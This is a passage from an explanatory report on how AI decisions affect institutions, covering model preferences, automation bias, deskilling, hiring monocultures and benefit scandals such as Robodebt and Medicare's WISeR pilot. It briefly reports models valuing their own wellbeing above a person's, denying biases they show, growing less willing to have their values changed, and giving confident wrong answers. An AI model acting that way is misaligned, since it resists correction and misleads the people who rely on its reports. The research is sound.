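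Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more coherent preferences. Their preferences were firmer and formed fewer cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also more consistent with the values they placed on its possible outcomes. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

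Some of these coherent preferences were disturbing. To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N lives from each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country if someone asks it directly.

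An exchange rate of ten to one can come from a strong preference between countries, or from a slight one in a model whose choices barely depend on how many people live. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). A rate of ten therefore requires a difference of 2.3 when a is 1, but only 0.23 when a is 0.1. Strong preference between countries and low sensitivity to the number of lives would both be serious faults in a system that allocates ambulances, but they call for different corrections.

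The forced choice may also exaggerate preferences, because a model could not answer that the lives were equally valuable. In the medical tests, GPT-5.2 gave different advice when it had to pick a letter, and in hiring, a preference for women almost disappeared when models scored one CV at a time. The wording also makes the results less certain, because models were asked which "implied state of the world" they preferred and might have treated a report about people in one country as a clue to what else was happening there.

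Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the preferences are more than a product of the questions. They could partly predict a model's utilities from its internal calculations, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that the models represent a ranking internally, but it does not show that a hospital's system would use that ranking when assessing a patient's file.

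### Coherent values and the right values

Coherence makes a system safer only if its values are good. Suppose an ambulance service must choose 1,000 times a year between two equally urgent calls, one from a rich district and one from a poor one. A system with no stable preference sends about 500 ambulances to each district. A coherent system that values people in the rich district very slightly more sends all 1,000 there. If the calls differ in urgency and the system cares only about urgency, coherence helps, because the system always sends the ambulance to the call it judges more urgent.

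Many systems may also share a coherent bias. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more similar as the models became more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. In the medical benchmark, a second company's model was somewhat better at catching errors than the model that had made them. If strong models share a ranking of lives, a second model will be less useful for catching mistakes caused by that ranking.

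Not all the values that emerged with scale were bad. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force. They were also less willing to have their own values changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that today's models actively resist such changes. In a trial, the team trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations outside its training. The assembly was based on census profiles, so no real citizens had deliberated about the values the model learned.

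### Who could judge the judgement

Posner and Saran compared models with the law and with judges' decisions, and Patel and colleagues compared them with the public's answers to brief questions. We can't tell from these comparisons whether an experienced asylum judge, a social worker or a refugee would consider a model's decision wise.

A better test would use pairs of cases that differ in one relevant respect. Two asylum seekers might each give contradictory dates for their imprisonment and tell a moving story. One has a medical record of a head injury that affects memory, and the other has a record of a broken arm. Experienced judges would probably excuse the contradiction more readily in the first case. A system that applies a strict rule about contradictions would excuse neither, and one that responds only to moving stories would excuse both. To show discretion, a system would have to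 treat the two cases differently.

Experts could compare the model's decisions with human ones without knowing which was which. Posner says that AI-written opinions can be hard to tell from those of human judges, which would make the comparison feasible. But polished writing might lead the experts to rate a model's decisions too highly, so they should rate each outcome before they read the reasons. People who have been through the asylum system could rate the same decisions, since they may notice harms that a judge would overlook.

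Experts in child protection and organ allocation may disagree about the right answer. A test of discretion would be more reliable if it required them to agree, as the NOHARM medical benchmark did for severe errors, but it would then leave out the cases on which experienced people disagree, such as whether a transplant should go to the sicker patient or the one who would live longer.

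## Whether people catch the errors of a more capable system

Experts who rate decisions without knowing which ones a machine made can judge each on its merits, but a reviewer at work usually sees the system's answer first and has to decide whether to overrule it. Institutions rely heavily on this review, and the European and Colorado laws both provide for it. It protects people only if reviewers notice when the system is wrong, and they may become less likely to notice an error as the system improves.

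Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial plants can add to human operators' difficulties instead of removing them. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who seldom runs the process loses practice, yet has to step in when it is behaving most strangely. In her account, a more advanced control system may depend even more on its operator.

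An official who signs off a system's decisions on benefit claims is in a similar position to a plant operator, but lacks the alarm or falling gauge that often alerts the operator to a failure. A wrongly refused claim looks like any other refusal until the claimant appeals.

### How far review can weaken

Suppose an old system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 60 per cent of its errors, so 4 per cent of all decisions end up wrong. A new system is wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, but reviewers trust it and catch just 10 per cent of its errors. Now 4.5 per cent of decisions end up wrong, slightly more than before, even though the new system makes half as many errors.

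With e for the error rate and c for the share of errors caught, the new system is worse whenever

c_new < 1 − e_old × (1 − c_old) / e_new

Here the right-hand side is 1 − 4/5, so the new system does worse than the old one if reviewers catch fewer than 20 per cent of its errors. The table keeps the old system fixed and varies the new one.

| New system's error rate | Share of its errors that reviewers must catch to match the old result |
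|---|---|
| 8% | 50% |
| 6% | 33% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 4% or less | None |

Modest improvements are therefore riskier than large ones, as long as the remaining errors are no more serious than before.

### Why careful people might check less

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who checks an AI's output and whose pay depends on whether the final result is right. The result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the worker misses the error, so checking affects the worker's pay less and less as the AI improves. The paper proves that the cost of keeping the worker attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes similar research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon.

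As an AI makes fewer errors, an employer has to offer a larger bonus to make careful checking worth a reviewer's effort. In an invented example, a careful check takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and raises the chance of catching an error from zero to 80 per cent. If the employer pays a bonus b for each correct final decision and the AI is wrong with probability p, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only when b × p × 0.8 is at least $1. The bonus has to be at least $12.50 when the AI errs in 10 per cent of cases, $125 when it errs in 1 per cent, and $1,250 when it errs in one case per thousand. A reviewer who skims under these conditions is not necessarily lazy or gullible, since the bonus may be too small to justify the effort of checking.

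An employer could instead plant errors among the files and pay reviewers for finding them, much as airport X-ray machines occasionally show screeners a fake image of a weapon. The employer, rather than the AI, would then determine how likely a reviewer is to see an error.

Mistaken beliefs can also weaken review. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a worker who divides limited effort between doing each project well and finishing more projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI raises their joint output. Underrating the AI only slows the gain, but a worker who overrates it withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. On this account, an institution could prevent this harm by telling reviewers how often, and where, the system fails.

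### Experiments with wrong advice

Many experiments have found automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports one of the clearest, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

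| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, so the experiment measured only how people respond to advice they think came from a machine.

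*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a larger study, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, sometimes unaided and sometimes with an AI's estimate of the risk, notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or both. They did well if they were more concerned about the real emergencies than about the other patients. With the most accurate predictions, they did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96 to 120 per cent worse, meaning that they either barely distinguished the emergencies from the other cases or rated the emergencies as less concerning.

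The losses were larger than the gains, but a good system produces far fewer losses. If every prediction were of either the best or the worst kind, the nurses would do as well with the system as without it when between 31 and 41 per cent were of the worst kind. A system that misled them one time in 50 would help them greatly on average, even if they never caught an error. But it could still harm patients whom an unaided nurse would have saved, since the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy. The researchers also developed the testing method that the article recommends, so an independent replication would be useful.

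Physicians respond to language models in a similar way. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

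That trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below the level people reached unaided.

None of these experiments compared a weaker system with a stronger one, so they show that people follow wrong advice, but not that they follow it more as systems improve. They may understate the problem for very accurate systems, because frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious. On the other hand, doctors may take more care with real patients than with written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in a trial in real clinics and found none. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help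 from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors would have caught.

### Errors that look like answers

Older evidence on language models does link size to errors that are hard to notice. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that early models often avoided questions they could not answer. Larger models with more training to follow instructions were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, including on hard questions where people checking the answers often missed the mistake. Reviewers can use an "I don't know" to decide where to look, so they lose a warning when a model stops saying it.

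Later models show that scale does not make this inevitable. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its o4-mini model declined to answer only 1 per cent of a set of difficult factual questions and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, with almost the same share of correct answers. Developers can therefore train a model to admit uncertainty, which matters a good deal to anyone who has to check its work. But an asylum file is much more complex than a short factual question, and a model may summarise one confidently without mentioning that it is unsure about a date.

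A capable model can also defend its answer. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is only indirect evidence about review, because the people in those experiments were forming an opinion or deciding whether to give money, not looking for mistakes. But a caseworker who doubts a refusal may well ask the system to justify it, and a system that argues better than an expert could talk the caseworker out of a correct doubt.

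### Who feels responsible for the result

Some companies now give AI agents a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a draft by researchers at Boston University and Boston Consulting Group, tested whether this changes how carefully managers check the agents' work. It surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents on its chart.

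In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. Everyone in the same field got the same documents. One group read that an AI tool had produced them, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee called Alex had. Across all the managers, the label made no detectable difference.

Among managers whose own organisations listed AI agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label did lower review accuracy, by about 16 per cent compared with the "AI tool" label. The accuracy score combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct. With the "employee" label, these managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. They were more likely to ask for a further review, by 22 points from a base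 of 50 per cent, which might make up for some of the missed errors if the next reviewer is more careful.

This result comes from a subgroup in a paper marked preliminary. If the subgroup made up 23 per cent of the experiment, as it did of the survey, it had fewer than 200 people across three conditions. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a version of the paper with a slightly different title came out in July. It describes the effect as if it applied to managers in general, but the March draft supports a narrower claim. Still, the documents were identical, so the change in the managers' behaviour had nothing to do with the system's ability. Even managers who thought they were checking a tool's work reviewed it poorly, averaging 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

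### Whether skill fades

Bainbridge's other worry was that people who seldom do a task get worse at it. The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that used such a tool on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the tool arrived and 22.4 per cent after.

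Something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the two groups of patients differed, and that adjusting for the recorded differences may not fully remove their effect. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

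| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their rate was no better than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so they had neither learned from the tool nor lost skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error in the final phase runs from about 23 to 31 per cent. The trial therefore casts doubt on a fall as large as the Polish one but does not rule out a somewhat smaller one.

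If doctors do lose skill, that loss has to be weighed against the benefits of the tools. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. A clinic that used the tool for every patient could find more adenomas even as its doctors' unaided skill declined. The decline would hurt patients when the software was unavailable, or when it missed a growth that a more practised doctor would have seen.

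*The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model of how much practice people need in order to keep a skill. The share of cases they must work through themselves is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how quickly people learn from dealing with a failure, and γ is how quickly unused skill fades. Suppose that skill fades at a tenth of the speed at which failures teach. People must then handle half of all cases themselves if the AI fails 10 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent if it fails 1 per cent of the time, which would leave little reason to buy it.

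That result depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If actively checking a correct answer builds half as much skill as dealing with a failure, the paper's figure drops from 91 per cent to about 17 per cent. The Norwegian results suggest that skill may fade slowly, at least over months, but nobody has followed people for the ten or twenty years in which the members of a profession could lose the ability to work without the system.

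### When overruling the system adds errors

So far the reviewer has only been able to improve a decision. Real reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. If w is the share of correct decisions that they change to wrong ones, the final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose reviewers catch half of a system's errors and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, review lowers the error rate to 6.8 per cent. But equally careful review of a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time raises the error rate to almost 3 per cent. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it were in the second situation.

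*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of those systems were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost all of them different from the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, and the advantage was larger where the AI was stronger than the people. People with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons,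 because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

The two figures are useful to different hospitals. One that now relies on unaided doctors can expect a gain from giving them AI, but one whose software already outperforms its doctors may lose accuracy by letting them correct it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. The physicians in the NOHARM trial likewise left out good advice from a newer model.

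This is a strong argument against asking people to second-guess every decision of a system that has proved better than they are. It is a weaker argument for removing people altogether, because a system can be better on average and still fail on cases that people find easy, as the nurses' algorithm did. The arithmetic also gives every error the same weight. A hospital could let nurses raise a patient's urgency but not lower it, so that their mistakes would cause needless examinations instead of missed emergencies.

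### Designs that have helped

Some changes to how people review AI recommendations have improved results in trials. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one such change with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, yellow or red light for each recommendation, based on its average rating from three models of different families. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

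The light showed physicians where to focus their attention, which a general warning cannot do. It may work less well outside the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors and other models had a good chance of recognising them. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models are more likely to make the same one, and a green light would then make the physician trust the mistake more.

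Explanations are a less dependable aid. In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Both findings can be true, because if an explanation makes people more willing to follow a system that is usually right, it raises both their average score and their risk of accepting the system's errors.

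Paying people to think can help too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses which changed with the situation improved the joint results of people and AI. But the bonuses demanded more mental effort, so people completed fewer tasks, which an agency with a backlog of claims might not accept. They could also discourage people from relying on an AI that was clearly better.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that the experiments differed in other ways. In the Nairobi clinics, where clinicians' notes showed fewer errors, the AI checked the clinician instead of the reverse. Clinicians keep practising and form a view before the software offers one. This arrangement also requires as many clinicians as before, so it has little appeal for an institution that buys AI to reduce its staff.

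## What happens when institutions hand over decisions in large numbers

An institution that uses AI to save on staff will let it decide many cases that nobody reviews closely. A person may then face the same mistake at one institution after another. Even a system that makes few mistakes may apply an unjust policy to far more people than officials could have.

### One score, ten employers

Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, each of which rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, about 1 applicant in 1,000 will be rejected by all ten, since (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. Half the applicants will be rejected by all ten if the employers use the same score and cut-off. Real job markets lie somewhere in between, because employers want different things but weak candidates do badly with most of them.

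Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured this in a real market. They obtained the records of 3.4 million people who sent about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose online games are meant to measure applicants' traits, such as planning ability and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

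Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were rejected for all of them. If four employers had each independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, only about 3 per cent would have been rejected by all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all of them, compared with about 1 in 6,000 on the same rough calculation. However, only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4 per cent is about 21 people. The figure for four positions is much more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 people. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the particular positions each person had applied for. For every number of applications, more people were rejected for all their positions than this baseline predicted.

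Some of this excess may have arisen because employers agreed about who was unsuitable. The researchers could not rule this out because they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They point out that in Kline's experiment, which sent invented applications to large US employers, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as independent decisions would predict. But Kline's team had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants across employers that do not share a supplier.

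At least part of the repetition had nothing to do with suitability for a particular job. The company kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for every new application, so if somebody played badly while ill, the same result counted in their application to the next employer. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer, and anyone assessed twice by the same model got the same score.

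When the researchers had 495 models assess 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also simulated applicants who chose among jobs linked to their own by shared applicants. These people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

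An average can also hide discrimination. US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. The company had tried to remove bias from every model, and across all positions the models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black people and 58.3 per cent from white people. This ratio of 0.90 passes the test. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions failed for Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions failed, and these received 14.7 per cent of all applications from Asian people.

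A failed test doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, and only about 40 per cent of applicants stated their race. The data end in 2022 and concern small models that classified game results, so they show what can happen when employers share a supplier, but not whether more capable models would make those outcomes better or worse.

### A better algorithm that makes hiring worse

Sharing an algorithm can also hurt the employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

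In an invented example, two firms are hiring from a pool with one outstanding candidate. Each firm's recruiter identifies her 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The algorithm identifies her 80 per cent of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 40% | 56% |
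| Its recruiter | 36% | 42% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40 per cent chance of hiring her, compared with 42 per cent if both had kept their recruiters. The chance falls because firms using the same algorithm miss the same candidates, whereas a second recruiter sometimes notices a candidate the first has missed.

In this example, the trap arises only if the algorithm recognises her between 75 and 84 per cent of the time. Below 75 per cent, at least one firm would do better to keep its recruiter. Above 84 per cent, the shared algorithm recognises her more often than the two recruiters do between them, so a large enough gain in accuracy removes the problem.

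Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the effect is general under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

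The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that firms acting in their own interest will always hire people whose total value is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would give. They call the result reassuring, although a loss of half would be very large. In the example above, the loss is about 13 per cent. The two firms have an 80 per cent chance of hiring the outstanding candidate between them when both use the algorithm, compared with 92 per cent under the best arrangement, where one uses the algorithm and the other its recruiter. The guarantee also requires every source of advice to be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An algorithm that regularly ranks good candidates from one group below weaker ones from another fails that condition, and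 the worst possible loss grows with the bias.

### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

Employers could avoid sharing one system by buying from different companies, but this helps less if the companies' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when they were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

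The questions may explain some of this. When strong models err, they may pick only the most plausible wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will count as sharing an error.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random from a set of 20, used it to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰), and if they had all used one model, it would have been 75 per cent. Using a variety of models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants without an interview, even though the models' errors were correlated.

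When each simulated firm could hire only one person, firms were least likely to hire the best-rated applicants if they all used the same model. They did best with the latest models from five companies, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the models' greater similarity. However, applicants who found a job got one they liked more when all the firms used one model, because a few applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

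Newer models show the same pattern more strongly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two AI-written answers was better. On one set of comparisons, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open models.

A higher correlation doesn't by itself mean that more people suffer the same mistake twice. If two systems each have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

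P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the averages that Hossain and colleagues report.

| Test set | Models | Error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Second wrong if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Five open models | 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 47% |
| RewardBench | Three leading models | 8% | 0.56 | 5% | 60% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Five open models | 35% | 0.29 | 19% | 54% |
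| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three leading models | 29% | 0.60 | 21% | 72% |

On the first test set, the leading models were so much more accurate that two of them were wrong together far less often, despite the higher correlation between their errors. On the second, they were only slightly more accurate, and joint errors were about as common as before. A second opinion was less useful on both sets. If one leading model wrongly refused someone, another would have a 60 or 72 per cent chance of doing the same, depending on the test set.

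Judging AI answers differs from judging people, and Hossain and colleagues could not identify what caused the stronger correlation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite pattern on 62 tasks. Its two best models, from the Claude and Gemini families, made almost unrelated errors (a correlation of 0.12), while the weaker models made very similar ones (0.90). One pair of strong models cannot settle the question, but the result shows that strong models do not always make similar errors.

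Different models can all fail on the same case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those problems. If the same is true of credit decisions, an applicant whom every model misjudges would gain nothing by going to another lender with a different model, and would need a person to review the file.

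### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Two of the best-documented failures of automated government involved very simple software. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. When the figures didn't match, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year. Someone who had no work for six months and then earned A$26,000 over the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported no income. The government then demanded the benefits back, and the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips.

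According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department expected to check nearly 800,000 cases in a year, up from about 20,000 when staff did the work by hand.

A more capable system might have flagged the averaging as a problem, but people in the government already knew about it. The royal commission into the scheme found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this use of averaging. Ministers had also been promised large savings, which depended on finding large debts. An accurate system would have found fewer debts, so officials would have had to give up either the savings or the accuracy.

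In one part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to choose which parents to investigate. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. A better model without that information might have flagged fewer innocent parents for investigation.

The worst harm came afterwards, from an all-or-nothing rule. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that under this rule, as officials applied it, a parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The courts upheld this reading of the law for years. Software that read every receipt would have found more small mistakes, so the rule would have ruined more families. A language model might have flagged the penalty as disproportionate, but lawyers and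 parents were already making that objection.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when its welfare office developed Smart Check, a model that would select benefit applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an account of the project in June 2025. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, left out nationality and gender, and paid for outside reviews. It also consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, which opposed the plan.

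The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged men and people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the bias in tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals instead. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

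A more capable model might have done better, but it would have learned from the same few thousand past investigations, which cover only what caseworkers chose to look into. It would also have needed the same trial, because the earlier tests had been wrong about bias. The software project failed, but the trial kept a biased model from going into full use, a safeguard that neither Australia nor the Dutch tax authority had arranged.

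### Medicare's pilot

The US government began a much larger experiment, called WISeR, in January 2026. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, now asks doctors in six states to get approval before they provide certain treatments, such as electrical nerve stimulation and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors who don't ask in advance have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. Private companies do the reviews with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) chose treatments with a history of fraud or waste.

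CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the safeguards. Software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and patients keep their right to appeal. The companies receive a share of the money they save Medicare but earn nothing from refusals overturned on appeal. CMS also audits their decisions, cuts their pay for inaccurate ones and can end their contracts.

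The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Companies often missed the 72-hour target for answering, and one request waited 83 days. Doctors reported that patients were in severe pain while waiting. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready.

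The refusals look high compared with those of private Medicare plans, which approved more than 92 per cent of requests at least in part in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. But CMS picked these treatments because it suspected many were unnecessary, so a higher refusal rate could be correct. A CMS official told reporters that he had expected some difference at the start. Nobody outside the programme can yet judge whether the refusals are correct, because CMS had released no comprehensive data by June 2026, according to a letter signed by opponents of the programme (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

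The payment rules are a stronger reason for concern than the refusal rate. According to EFF, poor quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5 to 10 per cent. Suppose a company earns $500 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. With the largest reduction, it still earns $450 for the refusal. If patients successfully appeal one wrongful refusal in five, the average wrongful refusal is still worth $360, less the cost of handling it. Only the threat of losing the contract would then give the company a financial reason to be accurate. A more capable model would not change these incentives, because the company could use it either to recognise necessary treatments or to write more convincing refusals.

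The clinician's review is meant to catch wrongful refusals, but reviewers tend to accept a system's advice. The effect in the first year will probably be modest, as KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* concludes, because few patients use these treatments. The effect could grow, since a planning paper from June 2025, half a year before the first decision, already discussed adding cancer treatment and air ambulances.

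### Prescription renewals in Utah

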